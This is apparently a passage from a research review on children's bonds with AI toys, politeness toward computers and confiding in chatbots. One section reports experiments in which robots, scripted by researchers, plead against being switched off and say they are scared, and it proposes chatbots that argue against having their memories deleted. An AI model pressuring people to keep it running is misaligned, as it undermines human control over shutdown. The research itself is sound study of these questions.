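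Talking toys existed before language models. Mattel's Hello Barbie, for example, used speech recognition. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) contrasts its narrow abilities with those of newer toys such as Curio's and Bondu's, which run on models like those in chatbots for adults. The newer toys can talk with a child about almost any subject.

Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre at the University of Cambridge spent a year studying AI toys and children up to the age of five. Their work included observing children with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, and holding focus groups with early-years educators. *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, says that the toys could support children's language but did poorly at pretend play and reacted inappropriately to emotions. Charlotte, a five-year-old, chatted happily with Gabbo and offered it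 a couple of kisses, but the conversation abruptly stopped when she told it that she loved it, according to The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026).

Furby could not understand what a child said, so it could not build on the child's story or contradict it. A toy that replies to the child's words can contradict the story or miss the joke. These problems look like a capability artifact, since a better model or different safety rules could fix them in the next version.

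Awkward replies may not put children off for long. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) cites a study of toys that simulated emotions and remembered what children told them. The children saw these toys as social beings even when the toys did not respond as expected. Similarly, Turkle's team had seen children make excuses for the robots Kismet and Cog when the robots failed to answer.

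Turkle contrasted dolls, onto which children project a character, with robots, which come with their own. This contrast is also less clear for the newest toys. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), researchers had schoolchildren bring familiar toys to class and design the characters those toys would have with a language model inside. Such a toy talks back, but in a character the child invented.

The study most comparable to the AIBO interviews is *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, in which children credited an AI bot with about as much ability to think and decide as a human, Ms. Shelby, but with much less ability to experience things. The AIBO researchers had counted intentions and emotions together as "mental states", so the children behind their 66% figure may have made a similar distinction. Age made no difference to how children saw the bot, whereas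 older children had found AIBO less real. The researchers suggest that children may stay unsure for longer about how real a bot is if it has no body. But these children had not lived with the bot as the children Turkle studied had lived with their Furbies, so it is still untested whether children would consider language-model toys alive in the way they did Furbies.

There is even less evidence on moral standing. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, preschoolers thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot, but made no such distinction when both had behaved well. Asking children to choose avoids the problem of the expensive computer, but the study was about robots, not toys that run on language models.

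Turkle's recent work suggests a bigger change. She has interviewed parents whose children are convinced that there is a person inside the computer or phone (Kitson, 2026, *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*). Her 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy*, describes an eight-year-old in Chicago who uses the same phone to talk to ChatGPT and to his grandparents in China, and sees them as the same kind of thing (as retold in Cooperman, 2026, also titled *Artificial Intimacy*). Turkle also writes that children who talk to her about chatbots show "no curiosity" about what a chatbot is. The Furby children puzzled over what their toy was and came up with a new category for it, but if Turkle is right, some children now put chatbots in a category they already had, people on the phone.

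This evidence is weaker than the Furby fieldwork. The evidence that children believe there is a person inside the machine comes from parents describing what their children think, and neither Kitson nor Cooperman says how many families Turkle spoke to. Turkle publicly asked for "parents using AI with kids" to interview in June 2025, and worried parents may be more likely to respond. The boy in Chicago may also know that ChatGPT isn't a person and be grouping things by how he reaches them. The children who rated Ms. Shelby and the bot differently could evidently tell them apart.

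### When the machine offers the care

Nurturing can hardly be the main reason people bond with chatbots and robot toys that need so little of it, but Turkle still explains the bond that way. "We love what we nurture," she told Laine Perfas (2026) in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, adding that generative AI had "reanimated" the line of toys that ran from the Tamagotchi to Paro. But ChatGPT doesn't need feeding, and Turkle's recent examples are mostly of chatbots that soothe and affirm the user. She herself complains that children have to do too little for the new toys, because they can win a robot pet's affection just by saying something nice.

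Attachment theory also distinguishes giving care from seeking it. A parent looks after a child but does not normally run to the child when frightened. A girl nursing a Furby is in the parent's position, so even good evidence for Turkle's claim would mainly be about caregiving. It would not show that people in distress turn to a machine, which the definition of attachment requires.

The early observations contain a few hints of people seeking care. A nine-year-old told Turkle how comforting it was to talk to her Furby. The AIBO owner who was unsure of his attachment also wrote that the robot "always makes me feel better when things aren't so great". In a Massachusetts nursing home, a 74-year-old named Jonathan kept My Real Baby, a robot doll designed to fuss for attention, in his room. He wished it were smarter, because he would rather talk about his problems to a robot than to a person.

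Children's affection for a toy doesn't depend on the toy seeming to need them. The preschoolers hugged and petted the stuffed dog about as often as AIBO, though it did nothing to prompt their care, and during a visit to a play centre Charlotte told Gabbo that she loved it. But a hug in a 45-minute session doesn't show a lasting bond, and prompts for care may still strengthen attachment over months.

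Makers can decide how needy a machine is. When a child ignored My Real Baby, it fussed, but its makers had it then fall asleep because they didn't want to upset children. A language model can express both need and care in the same conversation. Al-Sibai reports in *Researcher Studying Married Men With AI Girlfriends* that Turkle has taken an interest in machines that profess love for the user and also ask to be looked after. No one has tested whether the request to be looked after strengthens the bond. Researchers could do so by giving families talking toys that differ only in whether they ask for care, offer it or do neither. After two months, the researchers could record which children go to the toy when upset and which refuse to swap a working toy for an identical one.

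## Laboratory experiments on politeness, reciprocity and switching a machine off

Most of the research on Furby and AIBO relied on what children and owners said about their machines, and their answers depended on what they were asked. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University adapted social psychology experiments in which one person flatters, helps or questions another. They replaced one of the two people with a computer and checked whether the other still behaved the same way. Participants denied treating the computer socially, so the researchers relied on their behavior rather than their own accounts.

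Each experiment was a single session, so they can't show attachment. They matter because researchers use them to explain why anyone treats a chatbot like a person. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models that carry out tasks with some independence, still bases its discussion of politeness on the CASA effect.

### Why the response should be automatic

Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation for the CASA effect. For nearly all of human history, anything that talked or gave praise was alive, and usually human, so the brain evolved quick, automatic responses to social behaviour. Computers have not existed for long enough to change these responses, and a computer that praises someone's work triggers them even if that person knows it is a machine.

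*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) quotes Reeves and Nass's claim that "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". If this is true, experience with computers should not weaken the effect. Reeves and Nass did not consider this response anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief that requires effort.

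Nass and his colleagues limited their claim to machines that give enough social cues and that people see as the source of a message, unlike a telephone, which only carries someone else's. But Gambino and colleagues point out that nobody defined "enough", which makes the claim hard to refute, because the machine in a failed experiment may simply have given too few cues. A language model that holds a conversation should pass any reasonable threshold for social cues.

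The Stanford group reported many such effects. For example, people rated a computer higher if it was on their "team", and thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships than one with a male voice.

### Rating a computer to its face

A student will usually answer more kindly when a teacher asks how the lesson went than when somebody else asks. In the best-known experiment, published in 1994, Nass, Steuer and Tauber tested whether people would also answer more kindly when a computer asked about its own performance.

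The computer first acted as a tutor, presenting 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. Participants rated how much they already knew about each fact. The experimenter had told them that the computer would choose facts to suit their knowledge, but everyone saw the same ones. Participants then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. The computer told all of them that they had answered eight correctly and praised itself for supplying such useful facts, which made the polite reply obvious.

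Finally, participants rated the tutoring and the scoring on 21 adjectives, such as "friendly", "competent" and "fair". Some typed their ratings on the computer that had taught them, some on an identical computer in another room, and some used pencil and paper. In the text-only version, the computer had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer", never "I".

Each group had ten people. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The same-computer ratings also varied less from person to person, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

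Heyselaar ran the first direct replication of the politeness experiment in 2022, with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The study used the original scripts on a modern desktop computer. Of the participants, 74 rated the computer on that same machine and 58 rated it on a different one. Both groups gave it an average rating of 5.7, so the original difference in averages had disappeared, as had the difference in variation.

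Cohen's *d* expresses the gap between two groups as a multiple of the typical spread between individuals, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. It follows from the reported *t* value and the group sizes:

*d* = *t* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

In the original experiment, *t* was 3.5 and each group had ten people, so *d* is 3.5 × √0.2, or about 1.6. For the replication, Heyselaar reports a *d* of −0.03, meaning that ratings were slightly lower on the same computer. Its standard error is about √(1/74 + 1/58), or 0.175. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.31.

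| | Original | 2022 replication |
|---|---|---|
| People in the two groups | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating on the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating on the other computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Cohen's *d* | 1.6 | −0.03 |
| 95% interval | about 0.6 to 2.6 | −0.37 to 0.31 |

The upper end of the replication's interval is a fifth of the original estimate, so an effect near the original size is very unlikely among people like Heyselaar's participants. A small effect of 0.2 is still possible, but detecting it reliably would take nearly 800 people.

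### Why the effect may have gone missing

Heyselaar thinks the effect has faded. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that praised anyone was new to them. If the effect depended on novelty, Reeves and Nass's evolutionary argument is wrong as stated, because they held that experience would not matter.

In support, Heyselaar sorts earlier studies by how new their technology was, and finds the effect with new technology but not with familiar technology. The sorting is unconvincing. A car's voice navigation system counts as new in 2005, but a text chatbot counts as familiar in 2003. Robots count as new in 2016 and familiar in 2021. Without a measure of familiarity taken before each experiment, it is hard to tell whether novelty explains the results or whether knowing the results influenced the sorting.

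Gambino and colleagues suggest that people have changed in a different way: they still respond to machines without thinking, but now follow habits learned specifically for machines. For example, someone who rates a delivery app every week may fill in a rating form out of habit rather than politeness.

There may also never have been much of an effect. With ten people per group, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is at least 0.94, so any significant result will look large even if the true effect is small. If the true value had been 0.3, the experiment would have had about a one in ten chance of producing a significant result. Nass's group found the effect twice, once with a computer that spoke and once with text, which makes a fluke less likely, but nobody knows how many unsuccessful attempts went unpublished.

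Heyselaar raises another possibility: people now assume that computers share data. Participants who think a second computer will pass their ratings to the first have reason to be polite on both. The averages fit this explanation surprisingly well, since both of Heyselaar's groups were close to the original study's polite average of 5.6 and far from its franker 4.5. But the Dutch participants may just have liked the tutoring more than the Stanford students did. A pencil-and-paper group would have helped separate these explanations, because few people expect their answers on paper to reach the computer. Heyselaar left that group out, reasoning that people may answer differently on paper anyway.

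By this report's standard, politeness to desktop computers was never established, because the replication failed. The effect may still have been real among Stanford students at the time.

### Phones and robots

If the desktop computer offered too few social cues, a humanoid robot should bring the effect back. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, by Leichtmann and Nitsch in 2020, and records it as failed. They had 107 students at a German military university make small talk for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Afterwards, either Pepper, a smaller robot or a tablet read out questions about how likeable Pepper was.

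Pepper scored 3.05 out of 5 when it asked the questions itself, 2.78 when the other robot asked, and 3.09 when the tablet did. None of these differences was significant. But "failed" is a little strong for the comparison between the two robots, because Pepper scored 0.41 standard deviations higher when it asked the questions itself. The interval ran from −0.07 to 0.88, so the effect could be absent or large. The tablet result is harder to reconcile with the CASA effect, because students were just as kind about Pepper when they answered a device with no face or body. The chat was short and harmless, so they may also have had nothing unkind to hide.

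A 2018 smartphone study by Carolus and colleagues also had a mixed result, though Gambino and colleagues count it as support. Its 108 participants rated a phone almost identically whether they gave the rating on that phone or on another one the researchers supplied. They were less positive only when they gave the rating on their own phone. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people feel closer to their own phone and answer it more honestly. The difference was only just significant, and it is not the effect that Nass's group reported.

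### Returning a favour

People usually help those who have helped them. In 1997 B. J. Fogg, who worked with Nass, reported that they do the same for computers. Participants whose computer had given them useful help then did more work for it than participants whose computer had been useless.

Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, repeated much of this with psychology students at the University of Utah. The students imagined surviving a plane crash in the desert and ranked seven salvaged items by how much each would help them stay alive. The computer then offered to look up more information. The helpful version appeared to search 647 entries for 22 seconds, returned relevant advice and gave the student a score of 47 out of 50. The unhelpful version stopped after 89 entries and about two seconds, returned trivia about the history of the flashlight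 and gave a score of 13.

The computer then displayed a request for help in return, to learn how humans see colour. Students could rank as many sets of three colours by brightness as they liked, and each set counted as a favour. They ranked about 11 sets on average, and the computer's earlier helpfulness made no significant difference. Among students with the helpful computer, the more agreeable ones did fewer favours.

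This is weak evidence against Fogg's finding. The analysis covered 54 students, enough to detect only a large effect of around 0.8 standard deviations. The researchers also excluded seven others for doing an unusually large number of favours. If most of those seven had used the helpful computer, they may have been the people who felt they owed it something. Reciprocity towards older computers is in doubt but not refuted, and it remains untested with language models.

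### Manners with a language model

No one seems to have run the politeness experiment with a language model. The news outlet EnterpriseAM reports that about 70% of users said they were polite to chatbots in a December 2024 survey by the publisher Future. Of those, 82% said it felt like the right way to behave, and the other 18% worried that a future AI might hold rudeness against them. These users were deliberately polite and said so, whereas Nass's participants denied being polite. The survey can't show whether people also flatter a chatbot without meaning to.

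The closest experiment is in *How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026). American supervisors worked on two writing tasks with GPT-4o, and each was assigned to praise the model, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral. Afterwards they all wrote an email to an imaginary employee who had forgotten to test a product. Emails from people who had blamed the model contained more negative emotion (an average rating of 2.21) than emails from people who had praised it (1.38).

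The tone someone takes with a language model can carry over to how they treat a person, at least for a few minutes. The significant difference was between blame and praise, so it is unclear whether blaming made people harsher or praising made them kinder. The researchers assigned the tone, so the experiment does not show how people treat a language model when they choose the tone themselves.

Bernays and colleagues also found that raters who did not know which tone a participant had used judged GPT-4o to improve its answers more after praise than after neutral requests (3.70 against 2.84 on a five-point scale). This complicates any future politeness test, because users who have noticed the effect may be polite to get better answers. Users of the 1994 computer had nothing to gain from politeness, since it gave the same response whatever they typed. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that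 the link between tone and quality has not been stable across generations of models, so a study of one model may reflect habits that people learned from another.

It is also less clear what "the same computer" would mean for a language model. A participant could rate the model in the same conversation, in a new conversation with the same model, or in a conversation with a different company's model. People who are polite in the first case but frank in the second would be treating the conversation as the social partner. If they were frank only with the other company's model, they might be thinking of the company, or assuming that the first model remembers them.

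### Switching off a robot that objects

Reluctance to switch a machine off seems to be a better sign of concern for it than a favourable rating. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested this reluctance with iCat, a robot with a cat's face. Participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind with it and then had to switch it off, knowing that this would erase its memory and personality. iCat protested aloud, according to Őrsi (2024), in *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*. Everyone switched it off, but people took almost three times as long if the robot had been clever and agreeable, according to Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*.

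In another 2007 experiment, Bartneck's group asked people to destroy a small robot with a hammer. According to *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), people who had to smash a "smart" robot felt guilt and shame. Both results are hard to interpret. People may hesitate out of pity, but they may also be curious about what the robot will do next, or unsure whether the experimenter really wants them to wreck expensive equipment.

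Such doubts apply less to the study by Kahn's team, in which the robot Robovie protested at being put in a closet, because the team interviewed the children at length. But the experimenter, rather than the children, put the robot away, so the study recorded what the children thought of the act and could not show whether they would have refused to do it.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, let people choose whether to switch a robot off and included a comparison group. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden experimenter, planning a week of activities together and playing a game of either-or questions. Nao was programmed to be sociable with half of the participants, joking about pizza and saying it looked forward to its birthday,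 and to keep to the task with the rest. A voice over a loudspeaker then said that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. In half of the sessions, Nao responded by saying "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared.

| | Nao objected | Nao stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Left it on | 13 of 43 | 1 of 42 |
| Average hesitation among those who switched it off | 10.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

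The gap of 28 percentage points has a 95% interval from roughly 13 to 42, so the objection clearly had an effect. Surprise fits the results better than fondness for the robot does, since a plea is more startling from a robot that has shown no feelings until then. People were not significantly more likely to leave a sociable Nao on than a businesslike one. Those who switched off an objecting robot hesitated for 14 seconds on average if it had been businesslike and only 6 if it had been sociable. However, people who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards.

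Only some of the 13 people who left Nao on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to go against its will. Others were curious to see whether it would carry on, feared doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had been given a choice.

Őrsi and colleagues removed the free choice by telling 106 students at the start to switch the robot off when the task was over. The robot then asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. A third of the students disobeyed the experimenter and left it on. The share was similar whether students had supervised the robot (34%), worked alongside it (29%) or just listened to it talk (36%). Students were more likely to leave it on if they had positive attitudes to robots or if the request made them tense.

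Every robot in this study objected, so the study doesn't show how many people would have left a silent robot on. Only one person in Horstmann's study did so, which suggests the number would have been low. A laboratory may also inflate compliance, because a student who hears an unexpected plea during an experiment may reasonably conclude that the plea is the real test.

A machine can provoke such reactions without speaking. Oberlender and Erel had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm nodded and seemed to watch, and then switch the arm off. For half of the students, all the arm's motors cut out at once, as they normally would, and most of this group described the arm as having died. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself first, and most said it had gone to sleep. The reaction depended on how the arm stopped moving, so it is a capability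 artifact with no obvious counterpart in a chat window.

The finding about switching off robots rests on reasonable evidence, but no one appears to have run a similar experiment with a language model. The experiment would need some redesign, because closing a conversation leaves the model running on the company's servers for everyone else. To match the iCat experiment more closely, researchers could ask people to delete a companion chatbot's saved memories and personality. The chatbot could also argue with them, whereas Nao had a single scripted line. Users have protested when companies retired a model, but that is different from refusing to switch one off themselves.

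Bartneck thought people were wrong to hesitate, writing that current robots had no intelligence that would justify keeping them on, and that they "do not care" (quoted in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*). The point about intelligence is much harder to make about a 2026 language model than it was about iCat or Nao, so anyone repeating the argument today has to rely on the claim that the machine doesn't care.

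### How people treat machines compared with people

None of these experiments included a human partner, so they can't show whether people treat machines as they treat each other. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies that did make this comparison and pools the results of the 146 that could be combined. In each study, people dealt with either a person or an agent (a chatbot, virtual character or robot) that performed the task equally well. In some, the partners also looked and sounded the same, so only the AI label differed.

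The results below use Hedges' *g*, which is interpreted like Cohen's *d* but corrects for small samples. A negative value means people showed less of the response towards the agent.

| Response to the partner | Studies | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
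| Social presence | 9 | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Seeing the partner as acting on purpose | 11 | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Behavioural trust, such as relying on the partner at some risk | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

A *g* of −0.65 means that about three-quarters of the people with a human partner behaved more generously than the average person with an agent. But people were about as willing to trust an agent as a person, and the interval includes only small differences in either direction.

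This counts against the strong version of the CASA claim, in which people apply the same social rules to machines as to people. It is still consistent with a weaker version, because people showed machines some generosity, though less than they show humans. Zhou and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants saw other players leave an agent out of a ball-tossing game and compensated by including it, though less than people do for an excluded human. The switching-off results look similar. About a third of people gave in to a robot that acted frightened, and presumably far more would have given in to a frightened person.

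For most responses, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent difference between physical and virtual agents, or between those with and without a visible body. Competence was an exception, as people rated physical robots further below humans (−0.67) than they did virtual agents (−0.23). The researchers did not test whether the kind of agent affected prosocial behaviour or moral engagement, because those results varied so little between studies. With only eight or nine studies of each, a real difference between robots and chatbots could easily have gone unnoticed.

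None of the 162 studies used generative AI, the category that includes language models. Zhou and colleagues ran their search in February 2024, and the generative AI studies they found did not meet their criteria. Most of the agents ran on hand-written rules or older machine learning, or had a hidden human operator. The review therefore does not show whether people are also less generous to language models.

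Agents with hidden human operators offer some evidence about language models, because they can respond about as well as a person, which is roughly what a good language model now does while labelled as AI. People rated these agents about the same as human partners on rapport, empathy and similar qualities (0.12). They also rated agents that ran on their own about the same (0.02), so the quality of the machine may not have mattered much in a short encounter.

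Agents scored 0.71 standard deviations below humans on these qualities in studies where people imagined the encounter from a written description, but the difference disappeared in studies with a live exchange. People who have never used a companion chatbot may therefore be poor judges of how they would respond to one.

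## Laboratory experiments on confiding in a machine and feeling close to it

Before language models arrived, experimenters measured what people told a machine and how they felt afterwards. They reported that people disclose as much to a machine as to a person, and sometimes more, because they worry less about being judged. They also found that talking about feelings helps people whether they talk to a person or a machine.

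Like the politeness experiments, these were short, so only follow-up studies can show whether any closeness lasts for weeks.

### Confiding in machines before language models

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1996 meta-analysis which found that people admit more to a computer form than to an interviewer, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. But a form doesn't act like a person, and a machine that does might make people embarrassed again.

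Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that people revealed more to a computer when it first offered information about itself and when it worked up gradually to the intimate questions. Moon compared ways of asking, not a computer with a person, so the experiment can't show that people confide equally in both. Later attempts to get people to reveal more by having a chatbot talk about itself had mixed results, according to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*. One such chatbot drew deeper thoughts from its users over time, while another made deep disclosures but failed to foster intimacy.

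Gratch and colleagues had people talk aloud to a virtual interviewer, a character on a screen who asked about topics such as sleep, nodded, and said she was sorry to hear bad news. They told some participants that software ran the character and others that a colleague in another room was watching and choosing her lines. Separately, they varied whether software or a hidden person actually ran her.

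People who believed they were talking to software were less afraid of being judged (an average score of 16.5, against 18.6) and tried less hard to make a good impression. The real operator made no difference to either measure. The paper's test statistic for fear (*F* = 4.90, with 130 degrees of freedom) implies a Cohen's *d* of about 2 × √(4.90/130), or 0.39, not the 0.75 the paper reports.

The researchers recruited 239 people and kept 154. Most of those they dropped had named the wrong operator when asked afterwards, and people who doubt what an experimenter tells them may also be warier of confiding. The people who believed there was a human operator also believed that a stranger was watching them, so the comparison could not separate the two effects. One of them complained about being watched, which may have little to do with how people feel about machines: "I would have said a lot more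 stuff if they weren't there."

Gratch and colleagues had no objective measure of how much people revealed. Hatmaker, in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, reported that people confide more in a virtual human than in a real one, but everyone in the experiment talked to the same virtual human.

Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) did look at what people disclosed. Their 98 participants, a figure given in *Replika in the Metaverse*, chatted online about either a personal concern and how it made them feel or their schedule for the day. The researchers told half of each group that their partner was a chatbot, but a person wrote every reply. Ho reports in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that people who had talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than people who had talked about their schedule. They benefited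 equally, and disclosed just as much, whether they were told their partner was a chatbot or a person.

Ho's team had hidden people play the chatbot because no chatbot of the time could respond well to someone's troubles. Participants were thus responding to a supposed chatbot more fluent than any that existed, and Ho warned that real ones might not help as much. As with other studies that used hidden operators, better machines are less likely to overturn the result, but the result depends on what undergraduates believed about chatbots in 2018.

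The sample was too small to show that the two labels were equivalent. With about 49 people in each group, the margin of error on any difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Ho (2018) also reports, in a dissertation on the same subject, that disclosure behaviour and future well-being did depend on who the partner was.

### Making friends with pre-written replies

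Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, replaced the hidden typist with a language model. They used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. The 492 participants, students in Germany aged 18 to 35, each answered eight questions and after each one read a partner's answer to the same question. Some got small-talk questions, while others got more personal ones, such as what they value most in a friendship.

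Participants read answers written in advance, but random pauses of a few seconds made it seem that somebody was typing. Six students had written the human answers in a laboratory, and Google's PaLM 2 had written answers for six invented students in February 2024. The instructions to the model did not mention warmth or openness. The researchers presented every partner as 25 years old. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by picking one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness.

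When participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI-written partner (4.48) than to the human-written one (3.85) after the emotional questions. After small talk, they appeared to feel less close to the AI-written partner (3.82 against 4.33), but that difference was not significant.

Another 170 people answered the emotional questions after the researchers had told them, truly or falsely, that their partner was an AI. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label:

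| Average closeness after emotional questions | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| AI-written answers | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the overall averages that the paper gives for each source and each label. Differences down a column show the effect of what the partner wrote, and differences across a row show the effect of who the participant thought had written it.

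AI authorship added 0.63 points under the human label and almost nothing under the AI label. The paper's full title therefore ends "but only when labelled as human", which is stronger than the evidence supports. A significant effect under one label and a non-significant one under the other doesn't show that the effects differ, and the direct test of that difference was not significant (*p* = 0.155). The difference is about 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.4, so the AI's answers may have had the same modest advantage under both labels.

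Labelling the partner as an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation. More than half of that gap seems to have existed before the main questions began, when participants knew only their partner's name, age, home and course of study. From then on, closeness rose by 1.21 points with a supposed human and 1.03 with a supposed AI.

Companion chatbot users normally know they are talking to an AI, so the most relevant comparison for them is between correctly labelled answers. Human answers scored 3.85 and AI answers about 3.7, a small difference. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found a similar pattern in how heard people felt. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but believing that a message came from an AI made them feel less heard. With correct labels the two effects cancelled out,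 according to the summary of the study in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

Kleinert and colleagues think the AI's answers built more closeness because they revealed more. A word-counting program gave them a self-disclosure score of 38.0, against 32.3 for the students' answers, and participants felt closer to partners with higher scores. But the comparison includes only six writers on each side. And because the program counts words such as "I", "happy" and "friend", its score doesn't distinguish a painful secret from a cheerful remark about a party. The AI's answers may have been so open because an invented student risks nothing by sharing an invented memory.

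The same program includes the best test of whether people disclose as much to a language model as to a human. Participants scored 34.14 when they thought their partner was an AI and 34.05 when they thought it was human. The sample of 334 people was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. However, participants wrote about 8% less when they thought their partner was an AI (182 words against 198). *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, also found no difference in how intimate participants considered their disclosures to a chatbot and to a human.

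The finding that people disclose as much to a machine as to a person therefore holds only in part, because what they write is as personal but slightly shorter. There is only slight evidence for the stronger claim that people tell a language model more than they would tell a person. Among participants who believed their partner was human, those who read the AI's answers to the emotional questions scored a little higher for self-disclosure than those who read the students' answers (34.8 against 33.3), and the difference was only just significant. These participants thought they were confiding in a person, so the result doesn't show that people tell more to something they know is a machine.

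### One reply under two labels

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, tested whether people respond differently to AI-written replies when they believe a human wrote them. Across nine studies, 6,282 people read AI-written responses to emotional situations, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for the reply. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect appeared with different language models, lengths of reply and waiting times.

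*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the first study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among 272 people, the label changed empathy ratings by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. The replication's margin of error is about ±0.24, so the effect may not have grown, but there is no sign that it has weakened.

People may rate an AI's reply lower because they expect it to be generic or clumsy, in which case good replies should eventually change their minds. Or they may value sympathy partly because it takes a person time and effort to give. Desmond Ong, a psychologist interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, notes that empathy between people also builds a relationship they can turn to later. If people prefer human replies for reasons like these, better writing will not remove that preference.

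The details favour the second explanation. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. In Zhao's replication, the label significantly lowered ratings of how much the writer felt and cared, but not of how well the writer understood. People seem fairly willing to believe that a language model understands them, but less willing to believe that it cares.

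The label's effect also depends on the occasion and on which human the AI is compared with. In *The illusion of empathy*, people thought better of messages they believed came from a friend than of those they attributed to a stranger or an AI. They judged AI messages more harshly when the news was a terminal illness than when it was a birth. Most of the other experiments compared AI with strangers, so they probably understate how far AI messages are rated below those from someone's own friends.

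Ratings can also be a poor guide to what people would choose. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* notes that most experiments assign people a partner, whereas outside the laboratory they pick one. Some participants in the study by Rubin and colleagues said they would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

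### When the AI label helps

*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports a benefit of labeling a supportive message as coming from an AI. In two studies from 2021, participants imagined that a traffic jam had made them late for work at a university bookstore, and listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude about it. They wrote about how this felt, then all heard the same recorded message of support, which some believed came from an AI and others from a person.

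Those who believed it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged, by 0.34 standard deviations in January 2021 and 0.44 in October. They also reported less anxiety and stress. Whether the supposed person was a coworker or a stranger on a support hotline made no significant difference, so the relief did not come only from keeping the matter from coworkers. In 2023, Raveendhran and Foulk had people discuss their own bad encounters in live chats with a person or an AI, and again found less fear and better well-being among those who chatted with an AI.

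These effects on fear are close to the 0.39 calculated from Gratch and colleagues' 2014 data, even though one experiment used a talking character and the others used a recording. Both teams used versions of the same questionnaire. Fear of judgement seems to depend more on people's beliefs about the listener than on the listener's abilities.

The AI label therefore makes people feel both less judged and less cared for. This may explain why the label improved people's mood afterwards in Raveendhran and Foulk's studies but worsened it in those by Rubin and colleagues. Someone who has just been reprimanded may mainly want to avoid being judged again, while someone describing a loss may want sympathy. No one has tested this explanation by studying both situations in the same participants.

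Unlike Ho's team, neither of these teams compared talking about feelings with talking about something neutral. A person who feels better after telling a language model about a bad day might have felt just as good after discussing dinner plans. The finding that disclosure helps regardless of who is listening is still untested with language models. Testing it would take little more than repeating the 2018 experiment with a language model in place of the hidden typist and several times as many participants.

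### What is likely to change

The effect of what the machine writes is likely to change first, because it has already changed since the early experiments. In 2018, Ho's team needed a person to write convincing replies. By early 2024, a model given one sentence of instructions could build more closeness than students did, and that model was out of date well before the study was published.

The experiments also did not test much of what language models do well. Kleinert and colleagues' partners could not respond to anything a participant wrote, and participants in Rubin and colleagues' first study received a reply to a single account. A model that remembers the account and follows up the next day might have a larger effect. A single comforting message has less room to improve, since Zhao's participants already rated the replies about 8.5 out of 10 when they were labeled as AI and 9.2 when they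 were labeled as human.

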